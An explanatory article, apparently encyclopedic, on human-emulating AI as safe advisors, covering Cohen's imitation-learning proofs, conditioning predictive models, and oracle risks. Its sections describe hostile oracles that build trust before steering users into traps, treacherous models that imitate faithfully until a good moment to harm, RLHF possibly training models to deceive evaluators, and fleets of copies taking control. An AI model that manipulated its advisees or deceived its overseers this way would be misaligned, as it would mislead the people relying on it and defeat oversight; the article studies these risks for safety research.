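# Human-emulating AI as a safe oracle or advisor

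## What a human-emulating advisor is and what trusting one requires

A human-emulating AI is built to give the outputs that a particular person, or some human, would give in the same situation. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed using such systems as advisors. They hope to get expert help with hard questions, including questions about alignment, without building a machine that is smarter than the people it advises.

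Suppose a team has designed a new training method and wants to know whether it would keep a powerful AI system honest. They would most like to ask a researcher who has spent ten years finding flaws in such methods, but she has no free week until spring. Instead, they give the proposal to a model meant to answer as she would after a week's thought. Within minutes, it produces a three-page report concluding that the method fails at a step nobody on the team had worried about. If the report matches what she would have written, it is about as reliable as her own opinion and has the same blind spots, but if it only sounds like her, the team can't tell how reliable it is.

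The model in this story is an emulation. If its makers trained it on records of what the researcher wrote and did, it is also an imitator, and she is its demonstrator, the human whose recorded behaviour it learns to reproduce. It is an oracle too, because it only answers questions and takes no other action in the world. Not every emulation is an oracle, since some can send emails or run code. A superhuman chess program that only prints a recommended move is an oracle, even though it doesn't emulate anyone.

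### Three routes to an emulation

The most direct route is to record people and train on the recordings. The AI researcher Cohen (2019), in *Just Imitate Humans?*, sketched how this might go. Put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other material, and let them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes count as actions, and whatever reaches them between keystrokes counts as observations. A learning algorithm then looks for the group's policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations and actions. In Cohen's idealised version the algorithm starts from a set of candidate policies that includes the true one, gives each candidate π a prior weight w(π), and picks the candidate for which

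w(π) × π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

is largest, where a₁ is the first recorded action, h₁ is everything that came before it, and so on. Once the operators have enough data they freeze the policy and run many copies, much faster than a human thinks. Cohen had more than advice in mind: he asked whether enough of these copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He also granted that the recipe assumes unlimited computation and that real systems would have to approximate it.

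A second route starts from text that people have already written. A language model trains on an enormous amount of this text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one hundredth. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how such texts actually continue. The penalty does not reward a better answer than the one the writer gave. To produce text, the operator draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

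A model trained only in this way is a predictive model. Because it has learned from many writers, anyone who wants it to predict a particular one has to supply evidence of who is writing. Giving the model text or other evidence so that it predicts what would follow is called conditioning. The team might give it the researcher's name, a date, the title of her review and the full proposal, and let it continue from there. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) recommend using predictive models to predict the most useful outputs humans would produce, and warn against asking them to predict other AI systems, which may be unsafe. They also note that a user can condition only on observations. The team can give the model a sentence stating that the researcher thought for a week, but can't condition directly on her having done so.

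In 2023, the AI company Conjecture proposed a third route, in which designers would build a system from parts they understand and arrange them so that it reasons as people do. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* aims for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture calls this "logical" emulation. Either a neural network or ordinary code can carry out a given step of thought, as long as the result is what a human mind would logically do and there is no unaccounted-for behaviour underneath. Conjecture later described building AI component by component and using language models sparingly.

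The most complete form of human emulation would copy the brain itself. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, this work is still at the proof-of-concept stage for mice and humans. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and mapping every connection among them is far beyond what is now technically possible or affordable, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*.

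### Pretrained models and reward-trained assistants

Asking a commercial chatbot to answer as the researcher would is different from conditioning a predictive model, because chatbot developers don't stop at training the model to predict text. After that first stage, called pretraining, they apply reward training (reinforcement learning), in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's judgements of which answers are better. The training target is no longer what some human would have written next.

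*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) describes a pretrained model as a simulator, which can continue the text of any number of characters without sharing any of their goals. RLHF, in this account, turns the simulator into an agent with specific goals and behaviour. The paper classes ChatGPT and GPT-4 as agents, and today's leading assistants belong in the same category. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure how to classify such models. They think it plausible that many models still work as predictors after further training, but doubt whether prediction is the best description after RLHF.

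When the team asks an assistant to answer as the researcher would, they get whatever its reward training has made likely in reply to such a request. That could be a faithful imitation, or it could be a verdict that people tend to like, written in her phrasing.

### Oracles, and what an answer can do

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level. A system far above that level would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, which might be flawed, and the general problem of getting those goals right had proved considerably harder than expected. An oracle, a machine that only answers questions, looked like a way to make the problem smaller. Its builders might still be unsure of its goals, but it could act on the world only through its answers. Armstrong and his coauthors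 still found considerable challenges in this narrow design.

An AI that only answers questions can still cause harm, because people act on its answers. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) works through a small case. A chess player gets advice from a program much stronger than any human. The program is chosen at random to be either friendly, aiming to help the player win, or hostile, aiming to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which program was chosen. A hostile program cannot just recommend blunders, since the player would stop listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out to be bad several moves later, and it may have to recommend some strong moves first to win trust. A friendly program can also struggle to win trust, because the best move sometimes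 looks strange to a human, and a hostile program can offer any defence that a friendly one can.

Miller and colleagues proposed this design for others to build, so they have no games to report. Their reasoning still applies to the team with its three pages, which is in a worse position than the chess player. The player learns whether the advice was good within a few hours, when the game ends, but the team might learn that an alignment verdict was wrong only after building the system it was about.

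If a human-emulating advisor thinks like a competent human and no better, other competent humans have a fair chance of following its reasoning, and if it wants only what the researcher wants, it has no reason to set traps. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) goes further and argues that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction, since no human has ever gained total control over humanity. However, such an advisor could still be persuasive. Miller and colleagues observe that misleading a player well requires knowing what looks good to humans, and a system trained to reproduce human writing is likely to know a lot about this.

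### Five conditions for trust

The team can give the three pages the weight they would give the researcher's own review only if five conditions hold: the emulation is accurate, it is no more capable than a human, it has no aims of its own, no later change undoes the first three conditions, and the person it emulates is worth copying.

Accuracy means that the outputs are the ones the person would really give. Hubinger and colleagues saw a small failure of this kind in a version of GPT-3.5. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that unfortunately there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction claiming that the report presents a full solution. They say this is a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and that nobody can tell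 from it whether the model was making its best attempt. The model had already gone through some reward training, which makes the result harder to interpret. The team's prompt has the same weakness. "After a week's thought" may get them a review she would write in an hour, with an opening line saying she took a week.

If the model answered exactly as she would in every situation, it would also meet the next two conditions, because it could neither outperform her nor act on a wish she lacked. But the team can compare the model with her only on questions she has already answered, and they want to use it on questions she hasn't. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a model known only to have learned a prediction task could do anything outside the situations it was trained on. The team therefore needs separate reasons to believe that the model's abilities don't exceed hers and that it has no aims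 she lacks.

The human-level ceiling requires the system's abilities to stay within what humans could achieve. A user can push the system past this limit just by asking for too much. For example, a real solution to the alignment problem is very unlikely to appear this year, so if a prompt presents one as already written, a good predictor will treat that as evidence that something odd has happened. One explanation is that a malign superintelligence wrote the text and tricked the humans around it. In that case, the model's best prediction is what that superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a danger for powerful future predictors, but they had not seen it happen.

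An imitator could acquire aims of its own during training. Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that human decisions come from planning, so a competent imitator probably has to recover some planning process. It would then contain a learned optimiser, a part of a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. If training got the planning roughly right but the goal wrong, the model would match the researcher on routine questions and differ from her where the two goals favour different answers, perhaps on which alignment methods to reject. Cohen and Hutter reject Krueger's argument, along with five others.

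An emulation that meets all of these conditions can stop meeting them after further training. Suppose the first version works well, but its users find the researcher's verdicts too hedged, and the developer trains the model using their ratings as the reward. Users rate firm verdicts higher, so after enough rounds the reviews that go out under her name are more confident than she has ever been. Bereska and Gavves claim that RLHF directly optimises a model to deceive the people who evaluate it. This is a strong claim, and they support it by citing an earlier essay, without testing it themselves.

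The last condition is that the human being emulated is trustworthy. If a researcher judges a method unfairly because of a grudge against its inventor, a faithful emulation will too. Commenters on Cohen's post raised a deeper worry. They doubted that humans are safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and therefore doubted that imitations of them would be. Being one of ten thousand fast copies whose advice settles how people build powerful AI would be an extremely unusual circumstance. Conjecture, which does not claim that humans are "inherently aligned", argues that people have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well and no such experience with alien minds.

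### What the conditions cost

Each of these conditions limits what the advisor can do. An accurate emulation reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes along with her insights, and building one may take a lot of resources. In an unresolved exchange about *Just Imitate Humans?*, one critic argued that an imitator has to model people in detail whatever the task, while a reward-trained agent can skip whatever the task does not need, so the dangerous kind of system could well be built first. Cohen replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations those people will face, and that any agent able to take over the world would also have to model human strategic reasoning.

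An advisor limited to human ability cannot give the answers people might want most. If no human could say whether the team's method works, the correct output is a page that ends in "I don't know". Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a model limited to predicting the present will do only what somebody in the present could plausibly do, even if it is capable of more. Conjecture would seek confidence about the advisor's aims by minimizing computation that nobody understands, and concedes that this is a slower path to general AI. A ban on later changes means either giving up reward training or rechecking the emulation after each round.

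There may be nobody good enough to copy. The essay *Against mimicry* gives the example of robots, whose control systems routinely perform tasks that a human operating the same machine by hand would find very difficult. It suggests imitating a human who has help from an AI. That would improve the advice, but the team would then have to ask all the same questions about the helper that they were asking about the emulation.

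The conditions put little limit on how fast the emulated people think or how many of them there are. The team could have its week of thought in minutes, or put the same question to a hundred emulated researchers and look at where they disagree. In HCH, an idealised scheme whose name stands for "humans consulting HCH", each emulated person can pass sub-questions to further copies of the whole arrangement. With enough copies, the group may be able to do things no human could, even though each member stays below the ceiling.

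## The case that copying humans is safe in itself

Most people never do anything catastrophic, so a machine that copies them closely enough shouldn't either. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepted this reasoning for an agent that imitates aligned people well enough. It cautioned, however, that experts have to supply recordings of what they do, that these recordings may not show how they think, and that the copy has to perform just as well in situations the recordings don't cover.

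*Just Imitate Humans?* relied much more heavily on the idea. Cohen asked whether the frozen, fast-running copies of his recorded household could even produce a singleton, a single authority over the whole world. In the comments he added some details. Members of the household would take turns at the keyboard so that each got time off. Recordings from many households could be combined into one long history, with each observation labeled by household number. An operator would put a 2 before a question to get household 2's answer. The copies would write code, monitor computers and individuals, send phishing messages, earn money and manage other copies.

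Cohen expected the copies to be safe even if they were somewhat inaccurate. He argued that a copy would have to be extremely wrong about people to be completely indifferent to human life, and smaller mistakes about human values didn't seem world-ending to him. People also pursue their goals lazily and with common sense. If a scenario looked worrying, he suggested asking what the real household would do if somebody called them in at that moment. Cohen presented this as his intuition and asked readers for theirs.

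### Why a takeover would be a bad imitation

Six years later, in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter stated the intuition more precisely. They start from the premise that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and add that very few people in that position would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would differ from humans in both respects, so anybody could tell it apart from a person. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate people well, so it very likely won't do this.

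Much of the argument concerns the burden of proof. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, and Cohen and Hutter hold that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain, carefully justifying each step, how training could fail so badly at this. Most of the six explanations they reject involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own ends. Cohen and Hutter worry much more about reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict long-term planners without placing the same restrictions on imitators.

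The historical premise is true, but it only describes what people did with the power they had. Plenty of rulers wanted more control than they could get, so the lack of a world ruler may owe as much to weakness as to restraint. A single human-level emulation would be similarly weak, but the fleet of copies in Cohen's 2019 proposal would need the power to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth, which no human has ever had. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the related problem that large models trained on almost all written text can plan with a breadth of knowledge no single human has. For systems like these, the safety case depends mostly on the premise about extinction, which is that people with unlimited power might well become tyrants but few would want everyone dead. That premise is plausible, but not wanting everyone dead is a much lower standard than anyone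 would set for an advisor.

The argument also assumes that the imitator stays human-like in any situation where a takeover is possible, and no household recording contains such a situation. Cohen and Hutter think it would be "curiously cumbersome" for a model to treat people as human in most contexts and as perfect planners in a few special ones, and they expect training to disfavour such a model. This is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't give the operators anything to check before they deploy the copies.

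### An imitator that asks for help

The accuracy problem would shrink if the imitator could recognize unfamiliar situations and call a human. Cohen had already described a version along these lines in 2019, when Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pressed him for a precise design. This version never freezes. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the humans choose. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold ε, the humans choose, and otherwise the system does. Whenever the expected gain is below ε, the gap between the true policy and the system's predictions is less than ε divided by the probability the system currently assigns to the true model. Cohen measured this gap by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

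Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed a different rule for asking and proved theorems about it. They wanted an imitator that could work in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could repeatedly try the same task from the same starting point, as a driving program could if it got a new car after each crash. A sales representative writing to a client can't start over, and one bad email can change everything that follows. Even with restarts, mistakes can compound. In one earlier result, the bound on an imitator's error grows with the square of the task's length.

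As in Cohen's 2019 recipe, the imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the human demonstrator, each with a prior weight. When she acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability it assigned to her action, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior weights. The imitator doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about her.

Next, the imitator sets aside models whose posterior weight is too low. It ranks the models from highest weight to lowest and keeps a model only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose three models have weights 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The imitator keeps the second model, because 0.38 is more than 0.1 × 0.98, and sets aside the third, because 0.02 is less than 0.1 × 1. With a smaller α, the imitator is more cautious because it keeps more models,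 though it never keeps more than 1/α models.

The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability that any surviving model gives it. Suppose the researcher is about to call a proof step sound or flawed, and the two surviving models disagree about which she will choose.

| | "Sound" | "Flawed" | Ask the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
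| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two minimums add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks her with the remaining probability, 0.2. If it asks, she picks the answer and her choice updates the weights. If both models had given 0.7 and 0.3, the minimums would have added up to 1 and it would not have asked.

Suppose the first model is the true one. The answer "flawed" then has probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, compared with 0.30 if she had answered herself. As long as the true model is among the surviving models, each action is at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were acting, where θ is the probability of asking (here 0.2).

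Taking the minimum probability across models matters most when a wrong model is dangerous. For example, two surviving models might have equal weight, with the true one assigning probability 1 to the researcher taking a harmless action and the other assigning probability 1 to her taking a disastrous one. An imitator that averaged the models would cause the disaster half the time. An imitator that uses the minimum assigns zero to both actions, so it leaves the decision to the researcher.

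### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues first show that the true model stays in the surviving set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is one in a thousand, setting α to one in a hundred thousand leaves at most a 1% chance of ever dropping the true model.

Another theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

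E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The right-hand side is finite, so the imitator must ask less and less often, though it may never stop asking. For example, the sum of cubes is finite if the probability of asking falls as 1/√t. After a million steps, such an imitator would have asked about 2,000 times and would be asking about once every thousand steps. Since the imitator asks when its models disagree, their disagreement fades too. As long as the true model remains among them, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

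The most important result for safety concerns rare events. As the probability of any bad event over a fixed number of steps approaches zero under the demonstrator, so does the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model remains among those the imitator considers. The theorem doesn't need a limit on how bad the event could be. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for rare events because people keep devastating events very unlikely, and going from a one-in-a-billion chance to a 1% chance is far worse than going from 1% to 2%.

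But the second probability can fall extremely slowly. Even in a generous case, with two possible actions, 100 steps, a true model with a prior weight of one half, and α at 0.005, the theorem guarantees that the imitator's risk is below 1% only if the demonstrator's own risk is below one in 10⁴²⁰⁰⁰. Nobody could show that a human is that reliable. The guarantee is much stronger for things the demonstrator would never do under any circumstances. The imitator will never do them either while the true model survives, because (1 + θ) times zero is still zero. But no amount of recording can establish that a person's probability of doing something is exactly zero.

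These last results also assume what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. An advisor could easily break this condition. If the team would argue with the researcher about a verdict but accept the same verdict, word for word, from a model, events can unfold differently.

### The travel agency experiment

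Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation in which a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and photogenic food. Because clients like variety, she answers at random, saying "yes" with a probability of one third, two thirds or one, depending on the client and the question. Three clients and four questions make twelve probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee.

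A client leaves if the recommendations look wrong, meaning that some other set of four probabilities explains them more than 100 times better than the right set does. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after a single restaurant without one. The employee always knows what her clients want and hardly ever loses any. The imitator started with no information about the clients, and α was 10⁻¹⁴, which made it very cautious.

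Over 20 runs of 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps each, the imitator queried the employee 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client ever left. That is about 1.5% of the steps, which understates its reliance on her a little, because most steps contain no request and on those all the models give the same action, doing nothing. The employee handled about 4% of the requests, which arrive on three eighths of the steps. This is still a large saving of her time for a system that starts out ignorant.

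One of the runs also shows how the caution works. After 1,000 steps, the leading model assigned a probability of about 0.22 to one set of answers for the second client, while other surviving models assigned it anything from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator used the lowest of these, so it gave that set of answers on its own initiative with probability 0.11, half the leading model's figure.

The theorems do not explain this good performance, which was far better than they guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula for limited asking gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ on the sum of cubed probabilities, but that sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of this length. The task was also easy, because the designers had included the true employee in the imitator's list of models.

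### What the guarantee requires

The hardest requirement to meet for a real person is that the list of models must include the true demonstrator, which every theorem assumes. In principle the list could contain every program that runs within a certain time limit, with shorter programs getting more weight, but Cohen and colleagues grant that a computational model will never match a person exactly. They think a near match would plausibly give similar safety, but they leave the proof to others. Someone also has to choose α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true model. Nobody knows that weight, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on estimating it.

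A true model with a tiny prior weight could also make the imitator ask far too often. Cohen announced an early version of the result in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a hard case. In a simplified version, there are a million models of equal weight, and only one is right. If each question eliminates half the remaining models, 20 questions are enough to find the right one. But if each wrong model errs only once, and each at a different moment, a question eliminates only one model, and the human may have to answer almost a million. Cohen agreed that his method could do no better than this in the worst case, and that his proven bound was worse. In the published theorem, with α set in proportion to the true model's weight w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w.

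Cohen found the hard case preposterous as a description of early learning. Most wrong models of a person fail immediately, because they would not have predicted even her first paragraph. The published paper therefore suggests letting the human make all the choices for a while and using the resulting weights as the new prior. Christiano was more worried about the models that survive this stage, especially those that imitate perfectly until a good moment to do harm. If the true model takes just 100 more bits to write down than one of these, it starts with 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the weight. He thought a 100-bit difference would not be surprising in models a trillion bits long. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would be the longer one, because it has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to deviate.

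Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a way to ask the human fewer questions. In her simplified setting, there are two possible answers and the human is predictable. The system asks only when the weights behind the two answers are so close that harmful models could change which answer has more weight. If ε is a cap on the total prior weight of harmful models and δ is a floor under the weight of the true one, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. The first term is small because each early question removes about half the remaining weight. Christiano accepted this for predictable humans but thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The dispute therefore still depended on how simple a treacherous model can be, which neither side had a way to measure.

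Somebody also has to be available to answer the copy's questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy takes one second per step and the employee needs ten minutes per question. The travel agency's 32,768 steps would take the copy about nine hours, and answering its 487 questions would take the employee about 81 hours. Running the copy faster would hardly help. Dai pointed out that real people can't read everything a fast copy has seen. Cohen replied that they might review only the last hundred or so actions and observations, and he took learning new skills from a textbook off the list of jobs. Christiano also worried that large numbers of copies might all stop and wait for help at the same moment.

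An oracle can wait for a human's help more easily than a robot or a driving program can, because a written answer is usually not urgent. But the imitator is most likely to ask the researcher for help when a question is new and its models predict different answers. The team wanted an emulation of her because they had a new question and she was busy until spring. A cautious imitator could handle her routine reviews but still send her the important one.

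The exact method also takes too much computation to run at scale, because it keeps a weight for every model on the list and consults all the serious candidates at every step. This is manageable for half a million simple models of a travel agent. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and two coauthors said it was an open question how to approximate the method tractably, and that nobody had trained a state-of-the-art language model in a way that reflects it. They had hoped to use such an imitator as the starting point for reward training, and called for a major industry effort to build one. Until someone does, the safety theorems won't cover the language models people use, because they apply only to a system that is impractical as an advisor.

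Even a perfect imitator would do no better work than the person it copies, apart from being faster and more consistent. Cohen and Hutter had earlier designed an agent that tries to do better. Their agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which inspired the minimum rule, pursues a reward while assuming the worst about what it doesn't know, and defers to a human mentor when the outlook seems too poor. They expected it to outperform its mentor, because people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a later agent of this kind. Over T steps, the number of times it calls on mentors to explore grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, and the number of times it calls on them for safety stays below a constant. The main reason for trusting an imitator is that it aims only to do what a human would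 do, and this doesn't apply to either agent. A theorem about the newer agent also depends on how much prior weight the truth receives, so giving up imitation has not removed that difficulty.

Hubinger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same limit. They see no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people recorded, so a team that wants better advice than its own members can give would have to record someone more capable. A model trained to predict people in general might not need that recording because, given the right evidence, it could predict what a more capable researcher would write, even if none appears in its data.

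## Asking a predictive model what people would write

A predictive model can supply documents that nobody has written, if its users can describe circumstances in which a person would write them. Hubinger and colleagues think that conditioning a language model to predict humans, and never AIs, is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of it. Slightly superhuman work includes, for example, the results of a very long stretch of uninterrupted research. For most of their argument, they assume that training has produced a real predictor and not a deceptively aligned model, which would only behave like a predictor until it could pursue another goal.

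### What the cameras record

The proposal starts from a thought experiment in an earlier report by Christiano and others. A diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the camera may show the same picture it would have shown if nothing had happened. Someone who sees only the predicted picture can't tell whether the diamond is safe.

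Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model predicts what a camera records. This camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and split it into tokens. What people write depends on what is going on around them, so a good predictor needs some model of the world behind the text. Hubinger and colleagues expect this model to be detailed near the writer and rough further away.

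A prompt works like a picture from the camera. The model infers which states of the world could have produced the prompt, and predicts what the camera would record next in each of them. If x is the prompt, y a possible continuation and s a possible state of the world, then

P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(y | s, x).

The team choose the prompt x, but the model determines P(s | x) and may infer something they didn't expect. Suppose the prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but if it has the information that he grew up there, it might infer that there was an earthquake.

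One can condition a predictive model only on observations. The team would like to condition on a review being correct, but they can only give the model text that calls it correct, and people say that about wrong reviews too. They can add better evidence, just as a *New York Times* web address is better evidence that an article is real than the newspaper's name typed at the top of a page, but web addresses can also be false.

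Adding the Alignment Research Center's name to the "full solution" prompt changed the output from a denial that any single solution exists to a promise of one. The second text is more ambitious, though not obviously better. Hubinger and colleagues published their first attempt at each prompt, so they didn't pick flattering samples, but one sample each is very little evidence. Adding the name didn't seem to have this effect on the version of the model without reward training, which is the kind of model their theory describes best.

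### Fiction and false dates

A page called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. If the model assigns a higher probability to the joke, it will write a parody. Hubinger and colleagues propose adding evidence to the prompt that the book is serious. The prompt could show the book still online on several dates other than 1 April, along with detailed technical reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. Developers could also label every training text with its date and web address, so that users could specify both in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect these measures to be enough, and doubt that a model confusing fiction with fact could cause a catastrophe.

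Adding more evidence can backfire, however. If a prompt describes something unlikely enough, the model may infer that someone made it up to get an answer from a language model. It might then predict how that person would continue the prompt, which is useless. The paper leaves this problem to AI companies, which have to solve it anyway to sell a useful product.

The date is harder to control. The team might ask for a paper from 2050, when alignment research should be better than it is now. But a model has seen no text from after its training cutoff, so it may predict what somebody today would write under a false date. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its answers were unreliable, though. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same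 article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only weakly that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

They suggest training on texts in order of date, so that the model always predicts text later than any it has seen. Date labels might also work, if developers never put a false one in the training data. Researchers have since built models that make this easier to study. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series with a checkpoint for every month from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. The largest have 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the gap between these models and those with no cutoff narrowed as size increased.

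In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured the probability it assigned to each. The probabilities were lower for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. According to The Decoder's article, talkie's answers describe our time as one of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and call a second world war doubtful.

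That is a poor forecast, but a plausible imitation of somebody writing in 1930. A team that asks for research from 2050 may likewise get today's idea of 2050. Hubinger and colleagues don't take a side on whether to predict the present or the future. Researchers today know less than future ones will, but the future may contain powerful AIs whose writing nobody should read.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

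In another of their tests, GPT-3.5 continued the title "The future of AI" with a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." Earlier reward training may have made that line more likely. Still, the result shows that a model can start out predicting an article and end up attributing it to a machine.

Hubinger and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI improves. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a program by 2022. The same could happen with alignment research. The better the review the team asks for, the more likely the model is to predict one written by an AI. If that AI is malign, the most accurate prediction may be a review written to manipulate its readers.

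A model that predicts what a malign superintelligence would write can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. The paper compares it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. The researcher's advice would be dangerous even though his abilities are ordinary. The training data doesn't need to contain any writing by a superintelligence, because the model only has to represent the possibility that one exists.

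How dangerous a request is depends on two probabilities. Let m be the probability the model assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing and being able to fake anything the team might put in a prompt. Let p be the probability that people would produce the requested document in the ordinary way if no such AI existed. Given the document, the probability that the AI is behind it is

m / (m + (1 − m) × p).

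Suppose m is one in 10,000. If p is one in 1,000, the answer is about 9%, but if p is one in a million, it is about 99%. These numbers are only illustrations. The team wouldn't know the real ones, because m depends on the model's estimate of the world, not the team's.

Asking for very advanced research is therefore most dangerous when malign AIs are likely to exist, which is also when the team most need help. If malign AIs are unlikely to exist, asking is fairly safe, but the world was already fairly safe. The method reduces the overall risk only if the team can make the model predict humans even when malign AIs are likely to exist.

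One approach is to describe a world in which AI progress has stopped. The prompt might report that a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, or that a nuclear war has set civilization back but left enough alignment researchers alive to carry on for decades. These stories make new AIs less likely, but they can't push the probability of a malign author below m, because a superintelligence that already exists could fake the news reports.

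Asking for work completed in the next month leaves less time for somebody to build a dangerous AI, but it makes a major breakthrough less likely to come from people. The team could instead split the problem into modest pieces and run many separate predictions. They couldn't simply put one answer into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Each prediction also adds risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of imitating a malign AI, the team should expect about one such imitation per hundred answers. Extra answers add less risk if the risks are strongly correlated.

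Hubinger and colleagues also consider letting the model predict what AIs would write, but with a prompt describing a world in which those AIs are probably aligned. The team would need a good idea of how to align AIs to write such a prompt, and that is what they wanted advice about. Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would rule out much manipulation, but almost none of the advice people want comes in that form. A more modest option is to ask the model how to write safer prompts. Humans are more likely to make progress on that than to solve alignment outright, so the model is less likely to predict an answer written by an AI.

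### Keeping AIs out of the training data

Developers could make m smaller by training only on text from before powerful AIs existed and asking for predictions only up to the present. Models like talkie give some idea of how much less capable this would make a model. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin" that had the same design and amount of training computation but learned from the web. Talkie did worse on standard tests, though removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Given a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, the models trained on old text solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

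Part of talkie's weakness comes from poor transcription of its training text rather than the age of that text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better transcription could therefore recover much of the lost performance, but training text that ends in 1930 would still contain nothing about neural networks.

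Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. An earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the larger one has picked up some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Other AI models also influenced talkie when its developers trained it to hold a conversation. They used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to chat with it, and after reward training the smaller talkie answered in listicles.

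*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a stricter approach, used to train TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Every response in its conversational training came directly from documents written before the cutoff. Its conversational versions perform about as well as other historical models trained with modern AI supervision. This suggests that developers can keep modern AIs out of the later training and still get comparable performance.

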